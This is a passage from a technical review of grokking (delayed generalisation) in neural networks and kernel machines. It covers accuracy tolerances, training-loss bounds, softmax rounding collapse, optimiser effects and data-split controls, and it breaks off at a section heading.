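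$$L_{\text{train}}(t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\nu\, e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big], \qquad L_{\text{val}}(t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big]$$

The only difference is the extra factor $\nu$ in the training loss. The student quickly corrects its errors in directions where the training inputs vary a lot. Late in training, almost all of the remaining error lies in the directions with the smallest variance, where $\nu$ is close to $(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$. The ratio of the losses therefore approaches

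$$\frac{L_{\text{val}}}{L_{\text{train}}} \to \frac{1}{(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^{2}}$$

This is about 2.1 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 380 for $\lambda = 0.9$. Both losses eventually fall at the same exponential rate, $4\eta(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$ per step. On a logarithmic plot they become two nearly parallel lines, with validation loss above training loss.

If $\lambda$ is above 1, the training inputs do not vary at all in some directions, and the student never corrects its errors there. The training loss still goes to zero, but the validation loss levels off at $1 - 1/\lambda$ times its starting value, or one third of it for $\lambda = 1.5$. Without weight decay, this student therefore generalises perfectly only if it has more examples than weights. The division network of Power and colleagues had more than eighty weights per training equation.

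### From loss to accuracy

The student's answers are real numbers and practically never match the teacher's exactly, so accuracy needs a convention. Levi and colleagues borrow one from a 2023 paper by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, in which an answer is correct if its squared error is below a tolerance $\epsilon$. The error $D \cdot x$ follows a normal distribution whose variance equals the loss $L$, so the share of correct answers is

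$$A = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2L}}\right)$$

where erf is the standard error function. The same formula turns training loss into training accuracy and validation loss into validation accuracy. Accuracy is 8% when the loss is a hundred times the tolerance, 25% at ten times, 68% when the two are equal, and 99.8% when the loss is a tenth of the tolerance. At a quarter of the tolerance it is 95%, because errors of up to two standard deviations then count as correct.

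Levi and colleagues define the delay as the time between training and validation accuracy reaching 95%, which is the time between the two losses falling to $\epsilon/4$. The parallel lines make this easy to calculate. The vertical gap between them is the logarithm of the loss ratio, $-2\ln(1-\sqrt{\lambda})$, and dividing it by the rate at which the lines fall gives the horizontal gap:

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt{\lambda})\big)}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2}$$

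With a learning rate of 0.01, the delay is about 41 steps for $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 56,000 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$. The larger loss ratio accounts for only a factor of 8 in this increase, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The remaining factor of nearly 180 arises because both losses fall more slowly.

The formula is an approximation for very small tolerances. At larger tolerances, the losses reach $\epsilon/4$ before the lines have become parallel. Both losses are then still falling faster than their final rate, and the ratio between them is below its limit. The fuller late-time expressions that Levi and colleagues derive give the following times for $\lambda = 0.9$ and the same learning rate.

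| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Training accuracy reaches 95% | Validation accuracy reaches 95% | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | step 240 | step 4,500 | 4,300 |
| 0.001 | step 2,400 | step 22,900 | 20,500 |
| 0.000001 | step 31,400 | step 74,100 | 42,700 |
| Limit of very small tolerance | – | – | 56,000 |

All the rows describe the same student in the same training run. With a tolerance of 4, both accuracies would be about 95% before training began, so there would be no delay. With a tolerance of 0.001, the value Levi and colleagues used in their main plots, validation accuracy is only about 17% when training accuracy reaches 95%.

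### What the tolerance does and does not create

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of how accuracy is defined. Nothing happens to the student when a loss crosses the tolerance, and the late jump doesn't mark a change from memorising to understanding. This is a convincing account of the jump, since changing the tolerance moves it by tens of thousands of steps without changing any weights.

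The jump does reflect a real lag, though. At step 2,400, the validation loss is about 0.022, nearly ninety times the training loss of 0.00025, and neither loss depends on the tolerance. Stopping there would leave a student that does much worse on new inputs than on its training examples. Applying a tolerance converts this gap in loss into a delay measured in steps, and the length of that delay depends strongly on the tolerance chosen.

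The model also supports the claim that validation accuracy rises late because training loss is still falling. An identity in the derivation links the two losses exactly:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{dt} = -4\eta\, L_{\text{train}}$$

Validation loss falls at a speed proportional to the remaining training loss, so it would stop improving if training loss reached zero. With a tolerance of 0.001, training loss falls about 250-fold during the delay, from 0.00025 to 0.000001, while training accuracy has only 5 percentage points left to gain. For this student, the continued fall in training loss therefore produces all of the late improvement, and the tolerance makes that improvement look sudden.

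Some factors known to affect grokking do so in this model by changing the losses relative to the tolerance. Multiplying the student's initial weights by $\alpha$ multiplies both losses by $(1+\alpha^2)/2$, which affects accuracy in the same way as dividing the tolerance by that factor. Making the initial weights ten times larger is therefore equivalent to making the tolerance about fifty times smaller. Because the smaller tolerance produces exactly the same delay, a longer delay after a large initialisation does not by itself show that the starting weights changed how the network learns.

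Weight decay keeps both losses from reaching zero. When it is small, the validation loss levels off at $1/(1-\lambda)^2$ times the training loss, a factor of 100 for $\lambda = 0.9$. For some tolerances, training accuracy therefore reaches 95% but validation accuracy never does. Someone who chose one of these tolerances would report a failure to generalise, even though they would have reported grokking in the same run with a looser one.

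Adding outputs slows learning, which lengthens the delay, but it also brings the initial loss closer to the tolerance, which shortens the delay. For $\lambda = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.001, the delay is longest with about 50 outputs. Levi and colleagues also found that a version of their formulas closely matched a network with one hidden layer of 200 nonlinear units, so the result isn't limited to linear models.

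### One run, several accuracy curves

An appendix to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* tests the role of the tolerance in a deeper nonlinear network. The task comes from the same paper by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, and the student and teacher each have five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. The appendix plots accuracy for a single run at several tolerances, and only some of the curves show a striking delay. Training and validation loss stay together throughout the run. The appendix calls the apparent grokking a mirage produced by choosing a tolerance that gives a dramatic plot.

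This is stronger support for the accuracy-threshold claim than the linear model, where validation loss does lag far behind training loss. But it concerns regression, where the experimenter has to choose how close an answer must be to count as correct. Classification doesn't require that choice, because an answer is correct if the right class has the highest logit. The experimenter can still choose what percentage of correct answers counts as success.

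The same appendix covers a classification task, addition modulo a small prime, with a two-layer network trained on squared error without weight decay. Training accuracy became perfect at about epoch 2,000, when the training loss was about 0.06. The validation loss dropped below 0.06 only between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, which is when validation accuracy rose. A single loss level roughly predicts when each accuracy rises, much as in the linear model, but it doesn't explain why the validation loss took so much longer to reach it. The training loss also kept falling towards zero after epoch 2,000, so this run doesn't refute the still-falling-loss claim either.

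The appendix concludes that a delay in the loss implies a delay in accuracy, but not the reverse, and recommends studying the loss. *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy*, a 2026 blog post by Ziming Liu, gives a counterexample to the first claim. Liu trained a small convolutional network to sort images of blurred blobs into ten classes by the blob's position. Liu used 512 training images and 512 test images, and trained the network for 100 steps with Adam and no weight decay.

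Liu repeated the run at three levels of pixel noise. Without noise and at the middle level, validation loss clearly lagged behind training loss. Validation accuracy showed a small delay at the middle level and no significant delay otherwise. At the highest level, the network never generalised perfectly.

A classifier's cross-entropy can still be high when all its answers are right. If the network ranks the right class first on new images early in training but becomes confident only later, its loss on those images falls after its accuracy has already risen.

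Liu's example is very small. The whole run is shorter than many of the delays discussed so far, and according to the post, the downloadable code still has a bug. At the middle noise level, the test loss dropped below the training loss for some steps, which Liu did not expect. Still, one clear case would be enough to refute the general implication, and the arithmetic of cross-entropy gives no reason to expect it to hold. Loss curves alone are therefore not a safe replacement for accuracy curves, because a delay in loss may mean that the network gives wrong answers to new examples, or only that it gives right answers with little confidence.

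### Why the linear model cannot reproduce modular division

In the linear model, validation loss can never rise, because its rate of change is a negative number times the training loss. In the division run of Power and colleagues, validation loss rose for nearly 100,000 steps before it fell, which the linear model cannot reproduce with any choice of tolerance, learning rate or $\lambda$.

The division run also violates a more basic assumption of the linear model, that accuracy is a function of the loss. Under that assumption, a higher validation loss always means a lower validation accuracy, but in the division run validation accuracy did not get worse as validation loss climbed. This rules out the specific mechanism that Levi and colleagues solved, though some other smooth measure, such as the rank of the correct answer, could still cross a threshold late.

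Levi and colleagues accept this limit, writing in the published version of their paper that their mechanism is "clearly not a general theory of grokking" because it lacks the rising and falling loss and the special weight structures seen in other experiments. They do suspect that in other cases of grokking too, accuracy changes rapidly as the loss crosses some level.

As a preliminary check, they trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 48 with squared error, using between 50% and 90% of the table for training. They plotted accuracy against training loss and found trends similar to those in the linear model. The delay also seemed to grow as $(\lambda - c)^{-2}$, where $c$ is a constant. This growth resembles the behavior of the linear formula near $\lambda = 1$.

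This is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same. In these runs $\lambda$ was between about 0.05 and 0.08, where the linear formula predicts hardly any delay. The curve matches the data only because the critical value was fitted instead of fixed at 1, and many systems slow down in a similar way near a critical point. Training on squared error also avoids the growth of cross-entropy on confidently wrong answers, and that growth may be part of why validation loss rises in the division run.

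A more direct test would plot training accuracy against training loss and validation accuracy against validation loss. In the linear model, both sets of points fall on a single curve, so the lag in loss fully accounts for the lag in accuracy. If the same were true of a real network, the accuracy-threshold claim would be strongly supported. If validation accuracy differed widely at the same validation loss, the loss would not be the quantity crossing the threshold. This must happen in any run where validation loss rises and falls again while accuracy only improves.

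### Linear classifiers without a tolerance

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) show in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* that validation loss can rise even in a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy. In the version they analyse, every example has the same label, and the inputs are pure noise centred on zero. The classifier computes $S \cdot x + b$ from a weight vector $S$ and a constant $b$, called the bias. The solution that generalises ignores the input and relies on the bias. The overfitted solution uses $S$ to exploit a direction in which the training inputs happen to lie mostly on one side of zero.

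With many dimensions, such a direction exists for all the training inputs if $\lambda$ is above one half, but not if it is below. Above one half, the classifier keeps relying on that direction and never generalises perfectly. Well below one half, it generalises without much delay. Just below one half, the weights grow large along a direction that almost works, and the bias takes a very long time to outgrow them. In runs with 40,000 examples, Beck and colleagues found that validation loss rose before it fell, and that validation accuracy lagged clearly behind training accuracy, only when $\lambda$ was close to one half.

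Here an answer's sign determines whether it is correct, so there is no tolerance to adjust. Validation accuracy depends on the bias divided by the length of the weight vector, so scaling both equally doesn't change it. The delay in accuracy therefore reflects a slow change in the size of the bias relative to the weights. Validation accuracy rose from the start with plain gradient descent, but with Adam and $\lambda = 0.495$ it stayed at chance level (50%) for a while, as in the original grokking curves. Beck and colleagues regard this difference as superficial.

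*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* separates the two stages more explicitly. Each example has one weak feature that reveals its label and many noise features that are unrelated to it. The model multiplies the useful feature by a product of two weights, so it learns that feature slowly when the product starts small and the feature is weak. Each noise feature gets one ordinary weight, and the model quickly fits most of the training labels using chance correlations with these features. Validation accuracy stays near 50% until the useful feature dominates the model's predictions, and this happens even without weight decay.

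For 400 examples, 360 noise features and a useful feature of strength 0.01, the paper's formula for the delay without weight decay becomes

$$T_p \approx 500\,\ln\!\left(3 z_p\,\frac{1-\theta_0}{\theta_0}\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model's initial reliance on the useful feature, on a scale where 1 is full reliance, and $z_p$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the target accuracy $p$. If $\theta_0$ is 0.01, the model needs about 2,970 units of training time to reach 90% validation accuracy and 3,270 to reach 99%. The higher target adds only about 10% to the training time, whereas changing the tolerance in the linear regression model changed the delay tenfold. So the predicted delay is mostly the time the model needs to learn the useful feature.

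The paper's equations imply that the training loss still changes during this process, staying near 0.05 while the model relies mostly on the noise features and then falling towards zero as the useful feature takes over. The loss falls as the model changes which features it uses, so the still-falling-loss and accuracy-threshold claims don't have to both be true, even in a model this small.

The choice of validation examples can affect the delay as much as a tolerance does. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of points in a square, with the true boundary running through the centre. The few training points closest to the boundary, called support vectors, eventually dominate the gradient. If one group has more of them, they push the classifier's bias away from zero, which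 shifts the learned boundary off centre. The boundary returns only as the other weights grow, and they grow slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the training time.

Accuracy on validation points drawn from the whole square came close to 100% within about 100 epochs, because few of these points lie in the thin strip between the learned and true boundaries. Accuracy on points very close to the true boundary rose, dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. There was no delay when the groups had equal numbers of support vectors. Vedantam and colleagues contrast this with the model of Levi and colleagues, because the delay in their own results appears in the accuracy itself and depends on the training data.

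They also say that they do not observe grokking in its usual form, and an experiment with handwritten digits illustrates why. In a deep network trained to distinguish fours from nines, the output bias drifted as predicted, but accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed near 100%. A slightly misplaced boundary delays generalisation only on examples close to it, so it cannot explain why a network does no better than chance on a random half of the division table.

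## What a still-falling training loss does and does not explain

Part of the still-falling-loss claim must be true for plain gradient descent on the whole training set without weight decay. This method changes the weights only when the training loss has a nonzero gradient. If the gradient is zero, the weights and validation accuracy stay the same. As long as the steps are too small to overshoot, any late change in the weights comes with some fall in training loss.

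### The smallest fall that allows a late change

The size of that fall depends on how far the weights travel and how long they take. The calculation is easiest for *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights $w$ move continuously:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w)$$

By the chain rule, the loss then falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights:

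$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L \cdot \frac{dw}{dt} = -\left\lVert \frac{dw}{dt} \right\rVert^2$$

Over a time $T$, the total drop $\Delta L$ is the integral of the squared speed. The straight-line distance $d$ between the first and last positions is at most the length of the path, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that length:

$$d \;\le\; \int_0^T \left\lVert \frac{dw}{dt} \right\rVert dt \;\le\; \sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\int_0^T \left\lVert \frac{dw}{dt} \right\rVert^2 dt} \;=\; \sqrt{T\,\Delta L}$$

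Squaring both sides gives the bound:

$$\Delta L \ge \frac{d^2}{T}$$

The training loss drops least when the weights move in a straight line at constant speed, and any detour or change in speed requires a larger drop. This is a standard result. *On Gradient Flows with Obstacles and Euler's Elastica* (2019) proves it for flows that must stay within a permitted region, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) derives a version for flows of probability distributions.

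Suppose the weights move a distance of 10 in a time of 1,000,000. The loss must then fall by at least 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. In a network with 400,000 weights, a distance of 10 is a typical change of about 0.016 per weight. If the loss starts at 0.002, it could end at 0.0019, a drop of about 5%, which counts as a plateau under Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's 10% tolerance. So the weights can change substantially while the loss looks flat by a reasonable standard, even under pure gradient flow.

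Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A million steps at a learning rate of 0.001 give a $T$ of only 1,000, and moving the same distance then requires the loss to drop by at least 0.1. If a network's loss is already down to 0.002, it can't drop that much, and the weights can move at most 1.4. Plain gradient descent is therefore extremely slow once the training loss is low. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take about $10^{100}$ steps of gradient descent.

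With weight decay, the bound applies to the regularised objective instead of the training loss. Training on small random batches further weakens the link between the training loss and the movement of the weights, because the noise moves the weights even where the gradient of the full training loss is zero.

### Why the bound does not carry over to Adam

Most grokking experiments use Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, points out that multiplying all gradients by a constant therefore does not change the step, and that the learning rate roughly limits how far each weight moves per step.

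With a learning rate of 0.001 and 400,000 weights, one full-sized step moves the weights a distance of up to 0.63, so about sixteen steps in the same direction move them a distance of 10. If every gradient entry were 0.0000001, the loss would fall by only about 0.0006 over those steps. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, the loss would have to fall by more than 6,000 to cover that distance in sixteen steps.

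Liu, Cao and colleagues measured an average gradient signal of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ late in training, while Adam was still moving the final layer's weights by about $10^{-5}$ per step. At their learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would have moved a weight with that gradient by $3 \times 10^{-12}$ per step, about three million times less.

This amplification is limited because Adam adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the number it divides by, so gradients far below that constant produce smaller steps. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) describes the constant as an upper bound on how much Adam can amplify a small gradient. When gradients are above the constant, moving the weights a long way requires a nonzero gradient but hardly any fall in loss. For most published grokking runs, the mathematics therefore guarantees much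 less than the still-falling-loss claim requires.

### Lowering the loss without changing an answer

Even a large fall in training loss may have nothing to do with generalisation, because a network can achieve it by logit scaling. Take 97 possible answers and give all 96 wrong ones the same logit. If the correct logit leads by $m$, solving the cross-entropy formula for the margin gives

$$m = \ln\frac{96}{e^{\ell}-1}$$

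where $\ell$ is the loss. A loss of 0.002 corresponds to a margin of about 10.8, and a loss of 0.0002 to about 13.1. The network can therefore cut its loss tenfold by multiplying every logit by 1.21. These are the two losses that Tian and colleagues measured in their grokking run, so scaling alone could account for the whole fall.

The weights need to change even less. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^3$, so enlarging every weight by 6.7% is enough for the tenfold drop, and the weights stay in the same proportions to one another.

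We can measure how much of a fall in training loss comes from scaling the logits by comparing saved copies of the network from the start and end of the delay. We first subtract each example's mean logit, which doesn't affect the probabilities, and measure the typical size of what remains in each copy. We then scale the earlier logits up to the later size and recompute the training loss. If the loss drops from 0.002 to 0.0003 and the later network's actual loss is 0.0002, scaling accounts for most of the fall, and the remaining drop to 0.0002 reflects a change in the pattern of the logits.

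### Where the gradient points after the training set is fitted

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, investigated how much of training goes into scaling. Their main task was addition modulo 113, usually with 40% of the addition table used for training and no weight decay. They trained two models, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a one-layer transformer, and computed every update from the whole training set.

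They compared the direction of steepest descent with the direction of the weights. In a network without bias terms, moving along the weights only scales the logits, which they call "naïve loss minimization". After training accuracy reached 100%, the two directions quickly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer and weaker alignment in earlier layers. Networks with bias terms behaved very similarly, although scaling their weights does not exactly scale the logits.

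A cosine of 0.9 still leaves room for other changes. Under plain gradient descent, each component of the gradient lowers the loss in proportion to its squared length. In a layer with a cosine of 0.9, movement along the weights therefore produces about 81% of that layer's contribution to the falling loss. Movement in other directions produces the remaining 19%, and any change of rule has to come from that movement.

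As the logits grow, rounding eventually affects the computed loss. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, adds up one exponential for each answer, and once the correct answer's exponential dominates the sum, the computed loss rounds to zero. The correct answer's logit then receives no gradient, a state that Prieto and colleagues call Softmax Collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) places the threshold at a true loss of about 0.00000006. In 64-bit arithmetic the threshold is several hundred million times lower.

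Prieto and colleagues trained networks at 16, 32 and 64 bits and counted the training examples affected by the collapse. When they trained on 60% of the table, test accuracy started to rise, then stopped when the collapse set in. This happened earlier at 32 bits than at 64. When they trained on 40%, the training set was easier to fit, the collapse came sooner, and test accuracy didn't improve at any of the three precisions. The same pattern appeared with gradient descent scaled by the length of the gradient, so it wasn't specific to Adam.

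They also took a network that was on its way to generalising and, from epoch 6,000 onwards, multiplied the correct answers' logits by zero during training. This cut off the gradients through those logits, and generalisation stopped. The intervention is a rough imitation of the collapse, since it also changes the probabilities of the wrong answers, but the result agrees with the precision experiments.

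With plain gradient descent, rounding also erases many updates as the gradients shrink, because they become too small to change a 32-bit weight. Prieto and colleagues found that the share of updates lost this way rose substantially during training, and they could not demonstrate grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate.

### Two remedies

The first remedy replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

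$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

In what Prieto and colleagues call StableMax, the probability of each answer is still its share of the total. Suppose the correct logit is 20 and the other 112 are all −20. The ordinary softmax gives a loss of about $5 \times 10^{-16}$, far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to register, whereas StableMax gives 0.23. Doubling all logits lowers the StableMax loss to 0.06, so the gradient is still nonzero.

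With StableMax and no weight decay, the network learned modular addition and multiplication from the same 40% of the table on which it had previously made no progress. It also learned to determine whether three particular bits in a 40-bit string contain an odd number of ones. In all three tasks, test accuracy rose late, in plots that run to 80,000 epochs, and the weights grew substantially throughout. Late generalisation therefore does not require smaller weights.

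StableMax changes two things at once, however. It avoids the rounding error, and it also makes logit scaling much less effective at lowering the loss. Barron and colleagues separate the two with a repair that leaves the loss function as it is. For the correct answer's gradient, standard software computes the left-hand side of this identity:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-M}} - 1 \;=\; -\frac{e^{-M}}{1+e^{-M}}$$

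Here $M$ is the amount by which the correct logit exceeds all the wrong ones combined. The two sides are mathematically equal, but in 32-bit arithmetic the left-hand side becomes zero once $M$ exceeds about 16.6, while the right-hand side remains accurate up to about 88.

They tested the repair on $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy climbed to 61%. The margins then reached the threshold around step 1,250, and a spike in the loss reduced accuracy to 23%. With the repaired calculation, the network followed the same path up to that point, and its accuracy then rose smoothly to 85%. Both runs use the same objective, so they give cleaner evidence than StableMax does that rounding had interrupted generalisation.

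The second remedy of Prieto and colleagues acts on the scaling itself. Their optimiser, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient $g$ that points along the weights and keeps the part at right angles to them:

$$g_{\perp} = g - \left(\frac{w \cdot g}{w \cdot w}\right) w$$

They prove that a small enough step along $-g_{\perp}$ still lowers the training loss whenever $g_{\perp}$ is not zero. When training used these steps, training and test accuracy rose almost together, and the plain gradient descent version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. On modular addition, the best weight decay setting they found still led to overfitting before the network generalised, and stronger weight decay prevented it from generalising fully.

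One weakness of the experiment as a test of the delay is that ⊥Grad is active from the first step, whereas the measured alignment with the weights begins after the network has fitted its training set. Part of the benefit could therefore come from changing early training so that the network never memorises in the usual way. Switching to ⊥Grad only after training accuracy reaches 100% would show how much of the delay comes from scaling.

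Scaling also seems to matter less in ordinary training. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, ⊥Grad and standard training both reached 87.2% accuracy, and on ImageNet they reached 69.0% and 69.3% respectively. ⊥Grad did better on CIFAR-100, with 62.7% against 60.0%.

### Why the evidence cuts both ways

These experiments give considerable support to the still-falling-loss claim. Generalisation stopped when rounding removed the gradient and resumed when Barron and colleagues restored it. Prieto and colleagues found the same on a set of 200 handwritten digits after starting the network with weights a hundred times larger than usual. Nearly all training examples had a computed loss of zero, and test accuracy improved only once weight decay had shrunk the weights enough to undo this collapse. In these networks, learning stops when the gradient reaches zero, so the optimiser must still have something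 to reduce for generalisation to improve.

But the size of the drop in training loss does not reliably indicate what the network learns. Prieto and colleagues traced the path of the weights during training and found that plain gradient descent lowered the training loss while raising the test loss. With weight decay, gradient descent eventually moved towards weights that lowered both. ⊥Grad moved towards such weights directly, although it ended with a higher training loss than gradient descent with weight decay.

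Barron and colleagues provide even stronger evidence from runs on addition modulo 31 with weight decay. The logit margins grow until weight decay balances them, at roughly the logarithm of one over the constant that Adam adds to its denominator. When the researchers lowered this constant from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-16}$, the final margin rose from 17.9 to 36.8, which corresponds to a training loss more than a hundred million times lower. Average test accuracy was 100.0% at one end of the range and 99.0% at the other.

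⊥Grad also works by reducing the training loss, but it does so along a different route, so the word "only" in the claim is wrong. If the route determines whether the network generalises after 400 iterations or never, unfinished loss reduction doesn't explain the delay. The better explanation is that scaling lowers the loss more easily than changing the rule does, so the optimiser mostly scales.

Prieto and colleagues found that a simple rewrite of the standard loss code let networks keep learning after the recorded loss had reached exactly zero, apparently because of how the software computed the gradients. A recorded loss of zero therefore does not prove that the gradient is zero, and the true loss may still be falling after the plotted curve has flattened at zero.

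Rounding errors do create some late effects. Earlier researchers had reported that image classifiers, long after fitting their training set, suddenly become robust to tiny input changes designed to fool them, and had called this a form of grokking. Van den Beemt and colleagues reproduced the delayed robustness in small networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits with cross-entropy at 32-bit precision, but it disappeared at 64 bits. The attack used to measure robustness follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when rounding ruins that gradient. A stronger attack fooled the networks far more often. On modular arithmetic, more accurate arithmetic instead lets test accuracy rise further, so the rounding that produced the apparent robustness can't account for grokking.

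### The same optimiser on a different split

Another way to test the claim is to change the data and keep the optimiser fixed. Tian and colleagues did this with addition modulo 97, where the order of the two numbers does not matter. In a random split, 12 + 50 may be in the training set while 50 + 12 is in the validation set. They made a split that always keeps such pairs together, with 4,705 examples in one half and 4,704 in the other. They used the same transformer, optimiser, optimiser settings and training set size as in their grokking run.

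Across ten random seeds, each with a new split, validation accuracy stayed low and validation loss did not fall. Training lasted 150,000 epochs, about 150 times as long as the grokking run had needed to fit its training set. Tian and colleagues call this outcome "anti-grokking". Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, instead use the word for a collapse of test accuracy back to chance after a network has generalised.

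The two splits have the same number of training examples but different amounts of information. If a + b and b + a count as one sum, the table contains 4,753 distinct sums. A random half includes about 75% of them in at least one order, while the mirror-preserving half includes only 50%. Tian and colleagues varied this share by separating some mirror pairs and by changing the size of a random training set.

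| Training set | Distinct sums covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half the table, all mirror pairs together | 50.0% | Validation accuracy stays low |
| Half the table, 70% of pairs together | 64.8% | No complete grokking |
| Half the table, 60% of pairs together | 68.0% | Clear grokking |
| Half the table, random (about 50% together) | 74.7% | Clear grokking |
| 40% of the table, random | 63.7% | No complete grokking |
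| 45% of the table, random | 69.5% | Clear grokking |

In both series, grokking returns when the training set covers somewhere between 64% and 70% of the distinct sums. The agreement may be even closer, since keeping 60% of the pairs together should, by arithmetic, cover nearly 70% of the sums, not 68%. The number of distinct sums predicts the outcome better than the number of training examples.

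The control doesn't fully refute the still-falling-loss claim, because Tian and colleagues report how far the training loss falls after accuracy saturates only for the grokking run. They do report that the control's loss has similar spikes. It would be surprising if the control's loss had stopped falling once accuracy saturated, since modular addition has no wrong labels. A logarithmic plot of both training losses, with the values at matching epochs, would settle the matter. If both fall by a similar factor, a falling loss clearly isn't sufficient for grokking.

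Another of their experiments shows that a network can fit its training set without generalising. They trained on powers, $x^y$ modulo 1997 with $x$ and $y$ below 97, and combined the gradients so that each update lowered the training loss and raised the validation loss. Training accuracy reached about 100% while validation accuracy stayed near zero. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately raise the validation loss, so the experiment shows only that such weights exist and are easy to reach.

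Tian and colleagues conclude that delayed generalisation indicates that the training data contain too little information for the model's size. Their control supports this for their own setup, which had no weight decay, but the amount of information a network needs also depends on how it is trained. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the addition table modulo 113, which covers only about 51% of the distinct sums, and their network generalised with strong weight decay. Easier memorisation also makes the softmax collapse sooner, so rounding may have contributed to the control's failure. Repeating the experiment on the mirror-preserving split with weight decay, and separately with the repaired softmax, would show whether the missing sums or the training method kept validation accuracy low.

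## Generalisation that improves while training loss is flat

Gradient descent needs some training loss to work on, so researchers can never fully separate late generalisation from unfinished training in a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Emergence in non-neural models* by using a model that doesn't use gradient descent. The model fits its training examples exactly from the start but answers unseen ones correctly only after several rounds of learning.

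### Refitting modular arithmetic exactly

The model is a *kernel machine*. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the machine predicts the output for a new input by adding up that input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficients come from solving a system of linear equations, without a learning rate or gradient descent. Each output has one coefficient per training example, so the solution normally reproduces every training output exactly.

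Each input represents a pair of numbers $(a, b)$ modulo a prime $p$. It is a list of $2p$ entries, all zero except for a one that marks $a$ in the first half and a one that marks $b$ in the second. The machine gives each possible answer a score, and the highest score wins. The simpler of the two kernels in the experiments is

$$k(x, x') = (x^{\top} M x')^2$$

The feature matrix $M$ determines which parts of the inputs count towards their similarity. An ordinary kernel machine keeps $M$ fixed, but the Recursive Feature Machine that Mallinar and colleagues used updates it.

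1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that all input entries count equally.
2. Solve for the coefficients that fit the training set exactly.
3. Measure how strongly the fitted scores respond to small changes in each input direction, averaged over the $n$ training examples. If $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the scores at example $i$, this gives the matrix $G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i J_i^{\top}$.
4. Replace $M$ with the square root of $G$ and return to step 2.

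Each round discards the old coefficients and keeps only $M$. Directions that influenced the last fit count for more in the next one.

Mallinar and colleagues ran 30 iterations on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. At every iteration, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was zero to numerical precision. For the first eight iterations, validation accuracy stayed near zero and validation loss stayed high and almost constant. Both then improved sharply, and validation accuracy reached 100%. In an example run on addition modulo 59, validation loss began to improve around iteration 10, and accuracy jumped to 100% a few iterations later.

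The first fit fails because, with the identity matrix, $x^{\top} x'$ counts the numbers that two equations share. The equation 3 + 5 therefore resembles only training equations that start with 3 or end with 5, and all of those have a different answer.

By the end, the part of $M$ that links the two numbers has a striped pattern, in which each entry depends only on the difference between its row and its column. For two equations $a + b$ and $a' + b'$ with no number in common, the kernel then squares

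$$c(a - b') + c(a' - b) + \text{constant}$$

where $c$ is the list of stripe values and the differences are taken modulo $p$. The two terms pick out the same stripe exactly when $a + b = a' + b'$. Squaring a doubled value gives more, on average, than squaring the sum of two unrelated ones, so equations with the same answer now count as more similar. For multiplication and division, the stripes appear once the numbers are in the order of their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

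The stripes formed gradually while validation loss hardly moved. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the matrix was from a perfectly striped one and how closely it resembled the final matrix, and both measures improved at a nearly constant rate during those iterations. They also took an ordinary kernel machine, which cannot learn features, and gave it inputs transformed by a random striped matrix. This machine did better than the ones that had to learn their stripes, which is good evidence that the striped structure produces the correct answers.

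Validation loss plateaus too, so the plateau does not come from counting answers as right or wrong. But that loss averages over 61 scores, 60 of them for wrong answers, so it could have hidden a steady improvement in the score for the correct answer. Mallinar and colleagues plotted the loss on that score separately and found the same plateau.

Each iteration refits the model completely, so eight iterations are not comparable to eight steps of an optimiser. In the neural networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained for comparison, the training loss fell gradually throughout. One could therefore restrict the claim that training loss is still falling during late generalisation to models trained by gradient descent. But late generalisation alone is no longer evidence that a model was still fitting its training set, because this model generalised late after it had already fit its own.

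### How weight decay moves a fitted model

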